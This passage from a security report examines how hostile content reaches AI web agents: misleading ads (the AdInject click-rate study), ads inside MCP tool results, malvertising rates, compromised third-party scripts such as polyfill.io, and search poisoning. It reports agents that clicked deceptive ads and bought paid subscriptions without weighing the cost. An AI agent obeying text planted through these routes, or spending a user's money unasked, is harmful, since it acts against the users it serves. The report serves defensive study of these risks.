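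The most worrying result came from an ordinary promotion that required a paid subscription to enter a prize draw. Asked to find a contest and sign up, agents using GPT-4o and Claude bought the subscription in all ten runs, and those using Gemini did so in seven. Nitu and colleagues see this as a failure to weigh costs against benefits. A milder reading is possible, because the user had asked to enter and had supplied (fictitious) card details. The agents did not buy a subscription when it would only have made an article easier to read. Ads seem to have had the most influence when paying looked necessary to do what the user had asked.

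### Whether agents click hostile ads

In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ads designed to mislead an agent into clicking. The ads contained only text, images and links, with no program code. They assumed that the attacker knew neither the model nor the user's task. They ran 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of working mock websites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer.

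Click rates ranged from 21.57%, for a small model called UI-TARS working from screenshots, to 96.15%, for GPT-4o with both an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Both extremes came from OSWorld. On VisualWebArena, click rates depended on how the page was represented to the agent.

| Model | Accessibility tree only | Tree and screenshot | Screenshot with labelled elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 94% | 94% |
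| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 67% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 67% | 40% |

For comparison, the researchers tested an ordinary coffee ad on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving both models a tree and a screenshot. Neither model ever clicked it, so the agents were not clicking every ad they saw. An ad with a crude, generic injection also scored zero. The high rates came from carefully designed ads and cannot be applied to the crude texts that made up most of what Khodayari and colleagues found on the web.

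The tests also gave the ads several advantages. The researchers' own mock ad server inserted them into each page as it loaded. No ad company reviewed them, no auction decided whether they would appear, and no ad blocker blocked them. Because they were part of the page, they avoided the frame boundary that keeps many real ads out of some agents' input. The main tests used pop-ups. In the one setting where the researchers compared the two formats, GPT-4o's click rate was 94% with a pop-up and 77% with a banner. The results show what could happen after a hostile ad reaches an agent, but they don't measure how often one does.

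Wang and colleagues measured only whether agents clicked the ad, which is not in itself harmful. They argue that the attacker's next step would be easier after a click, because the attacker controls the page that opens. Agents often recovered and went on with the task. Given a tree and a screenshot, GPT-4o completed about 46% of its tasks with the ad present and 45% without it. Someone who checked only the final answer might not notice that the agent had left the site along the way.

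Both studies used models that developers have since replaced several times, so their rates are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The pattern across the two sets of results will probably last longer. In the first study, agents didn't click side banners that were only images, but the code-based agents clicked many of them once the researchers added a real button or, in some versions, descriptive text. The ads in the second study had readable text and working buttons from the start, yet agents never clicked the ordinary coffee ad, while they clicked the misleading ones many times.

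### Ads in the results of outside tools

Ads can also reach agents through the outside tools they call, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to other services. The agent sends a request to an MCP server run by a company or individual, and the reply goes into the model's input as text. If the reply contains an ad, no frame or script keeps it out of that input.

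Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, took a census of these ads in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, or endpoints, and 101,363 responded without requiring a login. They read how each server described its tools, then called tools that only look up information. They used language models with a common set of definitions to confirm which servers carried ads.

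They found evidence of advertising on 579 endpoints (0.57%). Of these, 226 returned ads in response to the test requests, while for the other 353 the only evidence was the server's description of itself. A statistical correction for servers that the first screening missed raises the number returning ads to about 496. Ads were rarer in packages that users install on their own machines, appearing in 52 of 122,656.

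These are commercial ads, not attacks. Most of those with an identifiable source are affiliate links, which pay the server's operator a commission if the user buys something. These links may lead to the same product the tool would have recommended anyway. The census matters for security because it shows who can put paid material into a tool's reply, and how much an agent can learn about that material before acting on it.

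| Who inserted the ad | Ads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operator | 2,807 | 54.4% |
| An outside service or other third party | 205 | 4.0% |
| Unknown | 2,151 | 41.7% |

Operators inserted 93% of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues could attribute. That share probably overstates their role, because operators leave the clearest traces and the unattributed ads may include some from networks. Still, advertising in tools looks very different from advertising on web pages. The researchers identified 173 ad networks that target agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. Judging by the census, an attacker who bought an ad from one of these networks would reach few MCP servers. This also makes defence harder, because no small group of networks could check most of the ads.

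The ads carry few signs that would help an agent recognise them. Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. Most links (64.9%) hid their destination, mostly behind an address on the operator's own server that redirects the visitor, so an agent would have to open such a link to find out where it leads. EasyList, a list of advertising addresses that many web ad blockers use, matched only 4.5% of the links.

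The researchers also found that repeating a query returned almost the same ads, but adding an intention to buy changed them substantially. A security team that tests a tool with a few general questions may therefore never see the ads that a shopping agent receives.

The census does not measure how often agents encounter any of this. It counts a server that nobody uses the same as one that handles millions of requests, and it leaves out 159,724 endpoints that require credentials. Pouryousef and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on advertising in MCP. They propose a standard annotation for every ad, which the user's software could display regardless of what the model writes. Honest operators could adopt it, but an attacker would leave it off, so a missing annotation would not mean that a result is safe.

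## Reading the measured rates of malicious advertising

Malvertising is the use of paid advertising to deliver scams, malware or other attacks. Published rates range from one impression in 20,000, on the cleanest of 13 large platforms that sell ad space, to about half of the ads in an academic study of browser notifications. The rates differ this much mainly because researchers and companies use three methods that count different things.

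| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' crawls | Distinct ads that a test browser collects | How often people see each ad |
| Monitoring on publishers' pages | Impressions | Sites that the monitoring company does not cover |
| Platforms' enforcement totals | Ads that the platform caught | Ads that it did not catch, and all impressions |

All three deal with attacks on people, so we have to work out what each number means for people before using it to draw conclusions about agents.

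### Crawls by researchers

In a crawl, researchers send an automated browser to many sites, save the ads that load, and test each ad and the page it leads to. For *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (2014), Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues crawled each site once a day for three months and collected 673,596 distinct ads. They recorded 6,601 malicious incidents, equal to about 1% of the number of distinct ads.

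Some of the pages came from an antivirus company's list of pages that had behaved maliciously, which could make the rate too high. The effect was probably small, because the 10,000 most popular sites supplied 77% of the ads and 82% of the malicious ones. Planted instructions, by contrast, were rarer on popular sites. An advertiser can pay to appear on a popular site, whereas a site operator who plants text reaches only that site's visitors.

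The 1% figure also depends on what Zarras and colleagues accepted as evidence. They counted 4,794 of the incidents because a domain involved in serving the ad appeared on more than five of 49 blocklists. Only 68 incidents involved an ad that tried to make the user download a malicious program. The figure is therefore closer to the share of ads with a suspicious source than to the share that would have infected a visitor. It is also more than a decade old, and some of the attacks relied on Flash, a plugin that browsers no longer run.

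The much higher figure of 51% comes from *Measuring Abuse in Web Push Advertising* (Subramani, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which studied ads sent as push notifications. Once a user gives permission, a website can send these notifications to the user's device even when the site is closed. The researchers started with 15 ad networks that offered push advertising, searched for sites that carried the networks' code, and had their browser accept every request to send notifications. In September and October 2019 they collected 5,143 push ads and judged 2,615 of them malicious. The figure covers only push ads, and an agent that declines notification requests would receive none of them.

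The study is more useful for showing how often blocklists miss malicious ads. Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal, two services that check web addresses, flagged fewer than 1% of the landing pages when Subramani and colleagues first submitted them. A month later, VirusTotal flagged 11%. Even then, the services identified only 968 of the 2,615 malicious ads. The researchers found the other 1,647 by grouping similar messages and inspecting them by hand. A crawl that checks each ad against blocklists only once may therefore miss most of the malicious ones. The 2014 study relied heavily on blocklists, so its rate may be too low.

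Two academic studies from 2026 measured narrower problems, so neither updates the 1% figure. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined deceptive advertorials, which are pages that resemble news articles but exist to sell a product. The researchers visited 450 news sites from two places in the EU and one in the United States between October 2024 and February 2025, and collected 186,124 distinct ad addresses. More than 10,000 of the ads, or over 5%, led to a page that had the features of an advertorial and was on a domain with signs of risk. These pages used tactics such as fake testimonials and hard-to-read disclaimers, which most readers would call deceptive selling rather than malware.

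They found that about one news site in three served such ads. A site counted if even one of these ads appeared on any of six pages during any of five visits from a given location, which is up to 30 page loads. A reader who opens one article therefore has a much lower chance than one in three of seeing such an ad.

The share of ads, however, is probably too low. In a manual check, everything the automated method flagged was a genuine case, but the method found only 60% of the cases that reviewers identified. In a separate random sample of 1,000 ads, two reviewers agreed that 157 led to deceptive advertorials, about three times the automated share. Papadogiannakis and colleagues deliberately chose a strict method and describe their result as a lower bound.

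*When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) examines 32,758 phone apps from four Chinese Android markets for full-screen ads that open after an incidental movement or touch. The ad network then bills the advertiser as if the user had shown genuine interest. Advertisers lose money to this fraud, but its prevalence in apps is weak evidence of what a browser encounters on a web page.

### Monitoring on publishers' pages

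Confiant sells software that detects and blocks bad ads. The software checks ads as they load on publishers' pages, so the company can count impressions instead of distinct ads. This method therefore comes closer than the others to measuring what people encounter.

Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2026) covers more than a trillion ad impressions in 2025, on tens of thousands of websites and apps that the company calls premium. It reports that one impression in 133 was dangerous or highly disruptive, a figure that combines security and quality violations. Security violations are attempts to compromise the user, such as malware, phishing, scams and forced redirects, in which an ad sends the browser to another page without a click. Quality violations include large files that slow the page, sound that plays automatically, and misleading claims.

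The mid-year edition, Confiant's *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2025), covers 550 billion impressions from the first half of that year. Comparing the two editions shows why the headline figure needs to be split into its parts.

| Edition | Period | Security violations | Quality violations | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | January to June 2025 | 0.32% | 0.96% | 1 in 78 |
| 2026 | January to December 2025 | 0.32% | 0.43% | 1 in 133 |

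The security rate was the same in both editions, at about one impression in 310, although the headlines make it look as if ads became much safer. The combined rate fell because Confiant narrowed its definition of a quality violation to include only confirmed interventions. In the mid-2025 edition, three quarters of the 7 billion impressions that Confiant called risky were quality violations, and ads with large files were the main cause.

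The security rate is therefore the better starting point for studying attacks, although security and quality issues are not neatly separated. Confiant's main security issues include "High Risk Business Partners", a category that seems to describe who handled an ad more than what the ad did. Confiant treats misleading claims as a quality issue, but a false claim about a product could easily affect an agent comparing products.

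Confiant's yearly security rate rose by about half, from 0.21% in 2024 to 0.32% in 2025. In the 2026 edition, Confiant added new threat categories to its security figures but describes the rates as directly comparable with earlier ones. The additions probably made little difference, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was already 0.32% without them. Confiant also states in the 2026 edition that risk increased every quarter, but the mid-2025 edition shows the security rate falling slightly, from 0.33% in the first quarter to 0.31% in the second.

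The Media Trust also recorded an increase, with 42% more malvertising incidents in 2025 than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *That attractive online ad might be a malware trap*. But this is a count of incidents, not a share of impressions, so it could rise because advertisers bought more ads or because the company monitored more of them. Both companies sell ad security, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that the problem is growing.

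Confiant's rate could be too high or too low for the web as a whole. Premium publishers that pay for protection may attract fewer hostile ads than sites with looser standards, and the software cannot count attacks it fails to recognise. But the company benefits from an alarming rate, and outsiders cannot easily check the figure because the mid-2025 edition identifies ten of the 13 platforms only by code names. The software also blocks bad ads, so some of the ads it counted probably never appeared on anyone's screen, and the rate is a better measure of what the platforms sent than of what people saw.

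Security violation rates also varied widely between platforms. In the first half of 2025, they ranged from 0.005% to 1.46%, or from 5 to 1,460 violations per 100,000 impressions. Eight of the 13 platforms had rates of 0.12% or lower, and only three were close to the average of 0.32%.

Google had the highest rate, up from 0.88% in the second half of 2024. Confiant attributes the rise to a hijacked campaign that promoted fake sites for Google Ads and Google's Authenticator app. Rates also changed quickly, and on one platform's worst day, 7.39% of its impressions were security violations. A publisher can therefore change its visitors' exposure considerably by choosing different platforms, and a single-day test of any platform could be misleading.

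### Google's enforcement totals

Large ad platforms also publish how many ads they reject. According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. It also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts.

The 99% figure is a share of the bad ads that Google caught. People could have seen the remaining ads, less than 1% of 8.3 billion or fewer than about 83 million, before Google removed them. The figure excludes ads that Google never caught, so it does not measure the share of all bad ads that the company stops.

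The total also does not show how often people saw the 83 million ads. They would account for 83 million impressions if each appeared once, and 83 billion if each appeared a thousand times. The report does not give the number of ads that advertisers submitted, so we cannot calculate what share broke the rules.

Most of the 8.3 billion removed ads were probably not attacks. Google links 602 million removals, about 7% of the total, to the policies most closely associated with scams. It also lists 1.29 billion ads removed for abusing the ad network, 755 million for breaking rules on personalisation and 373 million for trademark problems. The listed categories add up to about 5.3 billion, and an ad that breaks several policies can be counted more than once, so the breakdown leaves at least 3 billion removals unexplained.

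Google's 99% and Confiant's 1.46% can both be true. Suppose a platform rejects 99 hostile ads and misses one, which then runs for a week on thousands of sites. The platform has stopped 99% of the hostile ads, but the one it missed could still produce a large share of the platform's impressions. The hijacked campaign that Confiant describes would fit this pattern, because an attacker who takes over an established advertiser's account also gains the trust that the advertiser has built up.

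The two figures are more useful to a defender together than separately. Ad review stops a very large number of bad ads, which makes attacks through advertising harder. But some hostile advertisers still get through on the largest platforms, and even a few of their ads can reach many people.

### Why these are not rates of attacks on agents

The malicious ads in these studies target people. A tech-support scam shows a fake warning and a phone number, and an investment scam may use a fake video of a politician. An agent may never call the number or watch the video. Forced redirects are more relevant to agents because they need no click and could send an agent's browser to a page the attacker controls.

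Deceptive advertorials could also affect an agent, but usually only after it follows the ad, because the deceptive text is on the page the ad links to. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found that these pages contain more text than ordinary news articles, and that 44% of them dealt with sensitive topics such as health products. An agent researching a food supplement could open one and repeat a fake testimonial as evidence.

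The same studies could also miss ads that do target agents. Their definitions cover malware, phishing, scams, redirects and deceptive selling, but not planted instructions. An ad whose only malicious content was text addressed to an AI system might come from a reputable domain, contain no harmful code and pass every test. The rate for people could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for agents.

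The comparison is also harder because some advertisers use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to reviewers and scanners and a hostile one to the intended victims. Confiant found scammers using commercial cloaking software throughout 2025. Cloaking can also fool researchers' test browsers. Subramani and colleagues found that malicious notifications were much more likely to appear on a real phone than on software imitating one, and *When Ad Networks Misbehave* simulated realistic movement and use to make its test system convincing. Crawls may therefore understate how much malicious advertising people receive.

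It is less clear what a cloaked ad would show an agent. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, 2026) presents a classifier that separates people, ordinary bots and AI agents by their behaviour in the browser. It recognises agents by the traces that browser automation leaves, not by signs of reasoning, so it could become less effective if agents controlled the browser differently. An attacker with a similar tool could show agents the harmless page, as with scanners, or could target them. The study did not examine whether malicious advertisers use such detection.

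The rate for people may hardly apply to crawlers that collect text, so it would be a mistake to multiply Confiant's 0.32% by the number of pages a crawler reads. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which ads from more than 30 ad networks and exchanges did not end up in the scraped text. The test left out affiliate links, sponsored articles and ads that a publisher's own server inserts, so a crawler may still collect those.

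Agents that do load ads may visit different pages from the ones in these studies. Confiant monitors premium publishers' sites and apps, and Papadogiannakis and colleagues visited news sites. In HUMAN Security's data, most agent requests went to product and search pages. A hostile seller would have to get a sponsored listing past a different review process there, and neither set of rates measures how often such sellers succeed.

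The results also depend on the visitor's location. Papadogiannakis and colleagues found 223 domains hosting deceptive advertorials when they browsed from the United States, but only 93 and 88 from the two EU locations. The typical site showed fewer distinct ads to the American visitor, so the number of ads does not explain the difference. Results also varied by the site's home region, with about 23% of European news sites serving ads for these advertorials, compared with 42% of North American sites and 43% of Asian ones. An agent that runs in a data centre may appear to be in a different country from its user and so may receive different ads.

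In the first half of 2025, Confiant measured a security rate of 1.37% in Firefox and 0.25% in Chrome. It attributes the differences between browsers partly to who uses them and how those people browse. An agent may not resemble those users in either respect, so the figures don't establish that an agent would be five times safer in Chrome.

To measure the rate for agents directly, researchers would have to load the same pages with an ordinary browser and with several agents, record which ads reached each model's input, and check that text for planted instructions and scams. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, describes an open-source tool that does part of this. It fetches a shop's pages under several declared AI identities and compares the results with what a browser receives, but it checks only access and does not examine ads. The census of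 tool results by Pouryousef and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because it recorded ads in text that models read.

Researchers would also have to repeat the measurement regularly. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites network data in which crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Advertisers' reasons for targeting agents could change just as quickly.

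## Checking the outside scripts that pages load

An ad often sits in its own frame, but the script that requests it runs in the page itself and has much more control over the page than the ad does. Many scripts that count visitors, take payments or open a chat window also run in the page itself. An attacker who takes over one supplier of such scripts can change pages on every site that loads that supplier's scripts.

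### Why sites use other companies' scripts

The coffee grinder shop can add a chat window by putting one line of code in its page template. The line makes each visitor's browser fetch a script from the chat company's server. The shop doesn't have to write its own chat software, and the chat company can fix a bug for all its customers by changing one file. But the company, or anyone who takes over its server, can also change what the script does without asking the shop.

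The *Third Parties* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of the web, found that at least 90% of pages load something from a third party. The median page makes 83 third-party requests on a desktop computer, and on the 1,000 most popular sites the median is 129. These requests fetch images and fonts as well as scripts.

The true figures are probably higher, because sites increasingly route third-party material through their own web addresses and the Web Almanac counts it as first-party. An agent's filter that works by origin would also misclassify this material.

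### What a script can do that a framed ad cannot

A browser runs a script as part of the page that loads it, with that page's authority, whichever server the script came from. If a shop's page loads a chat company's script, the same-origin policy does not isolate the script from the rest of the page.

| Power | Script in the shop's page | Ad in a frame from another site |
|---|---|---|
| Read and rewrite the shop's text | Yes | No |
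| See what a visitor types into the shop's forms | Yes | No |
| Add text that the browser treats as the shop's own | Yes | No |
| Load more scripts | Yes, into the shop's page | Yes, but only inside the frame |

Text that a script adds to a page becomes ordinary page text, and ordinary page text reached every agent that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested. A defence that removes frames would not remove text added this way.

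A hostile script can also harm an agent's user without planting any instructions. It could change the price the agent reads or send the browser to another site. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not help, because the model would be carrying out the task correctly, but with false information. Crawlers and search assistants that download only a page's initial code avoid both kinds of attack because they never run the script.

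Site owners can restrict a frame further with a setting called a sandbox. The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter reports that sandbox use rose from 20.0% to 22.7% in a year. Nearly all sandboxed frames are still allowed to run scripts, but those scripts cannot rewrite the surrounding page if they come from another site. A shop could protect its page from a chat supplier's scripts in a similar way by putting the chat window in a frame.

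### Scripts that load other scripts

The chat company's script may load an analytics script, which may load something from an ad company. In *The Chain of Implicit Trust*, Ikram, Masood and colleagues (2019) call the shop's trust in the chat company explicit and its trust in everyone further along the chain implicit. They opened the main pages of the 200,000 most popular sites in an automated browser and recorded what each resource requested.

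About half the sites (49.7%) loaded material that the owner had not directly requested. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, the share was 55%. Most chains were short, but one on the Russian news site rg.ru had 38 levels because an ad company and another site kept loading content from each other.

Scripts' share of requests fell over the first three levels. Based on Ikram and colleagues' counts for each level, about one script request in ten was for a script the site's owner had not chosen directly. These later links also changed more often. In daily crawls of 1,500 sites, an average of 267 outside domains disappeared from one day to the next, 232 of them in the implicit part of the chain. A shop that reviews its suppliers once a year will therefore miss many changes.

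The 2025 Web Almanac reports a median chain depth of three and a maximum of 2,285. Ikram and colleagues, who ran daily crawls in 2018, may have counted levels differently, so we can't tell from these figures how much chains have grown since then.

The same researchers checked the outside domains with VirusTotal. At least ten antivirus tools flagged 1.2% of the domains as suspicious, but 73% of the sites loaded something from one of them. "Suspicious" also covers problems less serious than malware, such as sending private data over an unencrypted connection, and a few widely used companies account for much of the 73%, so the figure does not mean that 73% of popular sites served malware.

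### Integrity checks and content security policies

Browsers give site owners two main ways to limit outside scripts. The first is an integrity check, for which the owner records a fingerprint of the expected file. The browser compares this with the fingerprint of the file it downloads and can reject the file if someone has altered it (Helme, *Integrity Policy monitoring and enforcing the use of SRI*). The second is a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other material.

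The Web Almanac found integrity checks on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages. These figures overstate the protection, because a page can check one script and leave the others unchecked.

Content security policies appeared on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Sites most often use them to force encrypted connections and to control which sites may put the page in a frame, and neither use restricts scripts. Among policies with rules for scripts, 92% contained a setting that can allow any script written directly into the page to run. Report URI's *Ten years of web security* (2026) gives a lower figure, 46.8% of 170,057 policies in June 2026, probably because it includes policies with no rules for scripts.

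Even careful owners cannot check most scripts by fingerprint, because the scripts change. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites an earlier crawl in which only 3% of scripts had content that never changed. An integrity check would block the rest at their next legitimate update. A newer browser feature lets a site enforce integrity checks on its scripts, and *Intent to prototype and ship* (Kilic, 2025) describes it as already available in Chrome. This feature would help owners who forget to add a check, but it doesn't solve the problem of scripts that change.

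So and colleagues propose checking a script's properties instead of its exact content. The website's owner writes rules about, for example, where the supplier's servers are or which further scripts the file may load. A server checks whether the rules are met, and a small program in each visitor's browser blocks requests that break them. In simulated deployments on 450 domains, the system added a few hundred milliseconds to the first page load and almost nothing to later ones. It stops only changes that break the owner's rules, and it switches itself off if it repeatedly fails to reach its server.

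All these methods leave another gap for agents, because an integrity check covers the script file but not the text that the script downloads afterwards. If the grinder shop displays reviews through an outside company's script, the file could pass the check every day even if the reviews it fetches contain planted instructions.

### The polyfill.io compromise

A polyfill is code that gives an older browser a feature it lacks. Andrew Betts built polyfill.io in 2014 at the Financial Times, according to cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026). A site added one line to its template, and the service sent each visitor's browser the polyfills it needed. Browsers later gained these features themselves, but many sites left the line in place.

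In February 2024, Funnull, a little-known company that delivered files for other websites, took over the polyfill.io domain and the project's account on GitHub, where developers shared its code. Betts urged site owners to remove the script at once. On 29 February, Cloudflare's *polyfill.io now available on cdnjs* (2024) offered a safe copy that sites could use by changing the script's address, but many sites kept loading the script from polyfill.io.

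On 25 June, the e-commerce security company Sansec reported that the script was redirecting some phone users to a sports betting site. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) explains that the code ran only on certain devices at certain hours, and not when it detected a site administrator. So an owner who opened the site to check it might have seen nothing wrong.

Such an attack is hard to notice. After Sansec's report, Cloudflare searched its records of scripts in visitors' browsers and found traces of the attack from 8 June, 17 days before the report. Its monitoring product had recorded the evidence, but by the company's account, it found that evidence only once it knew what to look for. This casts doubt on the claim by cside, which sells a similar product, that such monitoring flags a trusted script as soon as it becomes malicious.

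Standard protections would have given mixed results. The service created different code for different browsers, so keeping a list of approved fingerprints was impractical. A content security policy that listed polyfill.io as an approved source would have let the altered script run. But the version Sansec decoded loaded a second script from an unrelated domain before redirecting anyone, so a strict policy would probably have stopped that version.

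Funnull denied wrongdoing. SecurityWeek's *Polyfill Domain Shut Down as Owner Disputes Accusations of Malicious Activity* quotes the company's claim that there was no risk because all content was "statically cached", which is hard to reconcile with a service that created code for each browser. The US government sanctioned Funnull in May 2025. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* does not name polyfill.io, but it accuses Funnull of buying a code repository in 2024 and altering it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites.

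Hudson Rock's *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery* links a North Korean operative to running the service. The security company found login details for polyfill.io's Cloudflare account in data that malware had stolen from the operative's computer. It calls the proof irrefutable, but the claim rests on the company's own interpretation of data from a single computer.

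### Why the counts of affected sites differ

Most early reports said about 100,000 sites were affected. cside argues that this number was only the default limit on results in PublicWWW, a search engine for web page code, and that its own search beyond the limit found more than 490,000. This is plausible, although The Hacker News (2024) attributes a figure of more than 110,000 to Sansec, which is above the limit.

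Censys' *July 2* (2024) used the company's scans of internet servers and found 384,773 hosts that referred to polyfill.io or its successor, polyfill.com. About 62% of them were on the network of one hosting company, Hetzner.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sansec, 25 June 2024 | More than 100,000 | Sites that embedded the script |
| cside, 25 June 2024 | More than 490,000 | Websites found in a search of page code |
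| Cloudflare, 26 June 2024 | Nearly 4% of all websites | Other people's estimates of usage |
| Censys, 2 July 2024 | 384,773 | Hosts whose responses mentioned either domain |

cside treats the Censys figure as confirmation of its own. The two agree that 100,000 was too low, but one counts websites and the other counts hosts, several of which may belong to one site. Censys also counted after the attack had become public, when many owners had already removed the script.

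Censys also found 1,637,160 hosts that referred to four other domains linked to the same account. Only one of those domains had shown signs of malicious activity, so this figure does not belong in the total for polyfill.io.

These figures count the places the attacker could reach, not the people who were redirected. Those places include pages belonging to Hulu, Mercedes-Benz and Warner Bros. A single compromised supplier could therefore put hostile text on far more hosts than the 285 where Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in Common Crawl, and on sites that agents are more likely to visit.

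### How other companies stopped the attack

On the day of Sansec's report, Google began blocking ads that led to online shops using polyfill.io. This protected people who might have clicked the ads, and it gave the shops a commercial reason to remove the script. Google's email to advertisers, quoted in TechRadar's *Thousands of websites told to ditch Polyfill service*, also named three of the related domains as possible sources of the redirects.

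Cloudflare can modify pages as they pass through its network, so it replaced links to polyfill.io with links to its safe copy. It did this automatically for customers on its free plan and offered it to paying customers as an option. It chose not to block the domain because that could have broken many sites. The replacement skipped any page whose response carried a content security policy, since the new address might have violated the policy. Some site owners who had set such a policy therefore had to change the links themselves.

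Namecheap, the registrar through which Funnull held the domain, suspended it on 26 or 27 June, depending on the report. This stopped the script on every site at once, including sites whose owners did not know about the problem. The service moved to polyfill.com, but SecurityWeek reported that that domain also appeared to be blocked.

Between 28 June and 2 July, the number of hosts using safe copies of the polyfill script from Cloudflare or Fastly, another delivery network, rose from 80,312 to 216,504. But in May 2026, cside still found 61,593 pages that contained the polyfill.io link. If another hostile owner gained control of a working polyfill.io domain, browsers opening those pages could run that owner's code.

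### More recent attacks

In 2026, attackers used a compromised outside component to add code to the website of Polymarket, a prediction market. The code stole cryptocurrency from visitors' wallets. cside describes the case but does not name the component's supplier. As in the polyfill.io case, the hostile code ran in visitors' browsers, but the Polymarket attack involved only one site.

Larger recent attacks have mostly gone through npm, a public library that developers download JavaScript packages from. The Web Almanac cites reports that an attack called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised more than 1,000 packages and infected more than 27,000 code repositories. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's stolen login details to put malware into Axios, a popular package for sending web requests. CrowdStrike's *STARDUST CHOLLIMA likely compromises Axios npm package* describes malware for Windows,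 macOS and Linux. The malware infected machines that installed the package, not the machines of website visitors.

Package attacks can still reach visitors if a developer builds the altered code into a site, which would then serve it from its own address as first-party content. An integrity check might not help, because the developer could record the file's fingerprint after the hostile code was added.

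Attackers also break into ordinary websites, sometimes many at once when the sites run the same vulnerable software. A break-in could be worse for agents than a hostile script, because the intruder can put text in the page's initial code, where crawlers and simple search assistants will read it too. Intruders could also have planted some of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues counted as the work of sites' operators.

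### The evidence about agents

The threat to agents from compromised script suppliers is mostly inferred from attacks on people. The polyfill.io code that Sansec published contains no text addressed to AI systems. CNCF's *Polyfill.io Infrastructure Takeover Leading to Malware Distribution*, an industry record of the incident, notes that researchers saw only redirects, but that whoever controlled the domain could have run any code in visitors' browsers. That code could have included instructions for agents, but there is no sign that it did.

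The closest evidence concerning agents comes from Unit 42, which found an instruction planted in a script on a site's own landing page. No outside supplier was involved, and an agent could have avoided the instruction by avoiding the site. Still, the case confirms that attackers already use scripts to deliver planted instructions.

The polyfill.io redirect would have missed many agents because it did not affect desktop computers. An attacker targeting agents would choose different victims, so the number of phone users affected would be a poor guide to the number of agents at risk.

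There is also no rate for outside scripts comparable to Confiant's figure of one ad impression in 310. The attack on polyfill.io followed about ten years of normal service and lasted at least 18 days, from the first trace Cloudflare found to the domain's suspension. An agent's exposure would look very small when averaged over those years, but during the attack the agent could have encountered hostile code on hundreds of thousands of sites.

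## Checking how search brings an agent to a hostile page

An attacker who compromises a script supplier reaches agents on sites the agents would have visited anyway. Search can bring an agent to a site it had no earlier reason to visit, including one the attacker built. The attacker controls every word on a site they built, so a filter that separates first-party from third-party content gives no protection there.

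A search engine affects how many agents read a page, but not what the page contains. Suppose agents run 100,000 searches a day for coffee grinders, a hostile page appears in the results of 1% of them, and agents open it one time in five. The page then gets 200 visits a day. If a better ranking put it in 10% of the results and agents kept opening it at the same rate, it would get 2,000.

### How an agent chooses pages

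An agent searching the web writes its own queries, chooses from the ranked results and fetches their text. The user usually sees only the answer and a few links, so nobody may notice an odd address that would have put off a person reading the results.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. When a chatbot searched the web, it often ran several queries for one request.

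| Chatbot | Queries per request | Results per request | Share of results cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

Models also differ in how often they search. When given the same 1,000 requests through their APIs, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Other things being equal, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has nearly six times as many chances to encounter a hostile result.

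Agents also reuse words from earlier results in later queries. A hostile page could therefore influence what an agent searches for next, although Amani and colleagues did not test this.

The links in an answer don't show everything the model read. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers matched a search result that the answer did not cite. A user who checks every link may still miss the page that a false claim came from.

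### How rank and reputation affect the choice

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), researchers gave agents search results that included pages supporting a right answer and pages supporting a wrong one, and changed only the order of the pages. The order seemed to matter more when agents had to search and open pages themselves than when they received every page in full.

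Claude Opus 5 opened the page with the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that page in 193 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Making an agent open more pages might therefore help Claude Opus 5 but would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The search results in this experiment showed nine-word extracts, which often revealed a page's main claim. An agent could pick up a false claim from the results without opening the page. A log that records only the pages an agent opened would not show this exposure.

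Agents also favour some sources over others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) measures this preference in web searches, controlling for position and comparing only items that meet the user's request equally well. The study is about honest providers losing out, but a fraudster who copies a well-known brand might benefit from the same preference.

### The campaigns that Zscaler found

SEO poisoning means manipulating search rankings so that a hostile page appears among the results. On 6 July 2026, Mascellino reported that Zscaler had found two campaigns that combined SEO poisoning with instructions aimed at AI agents.

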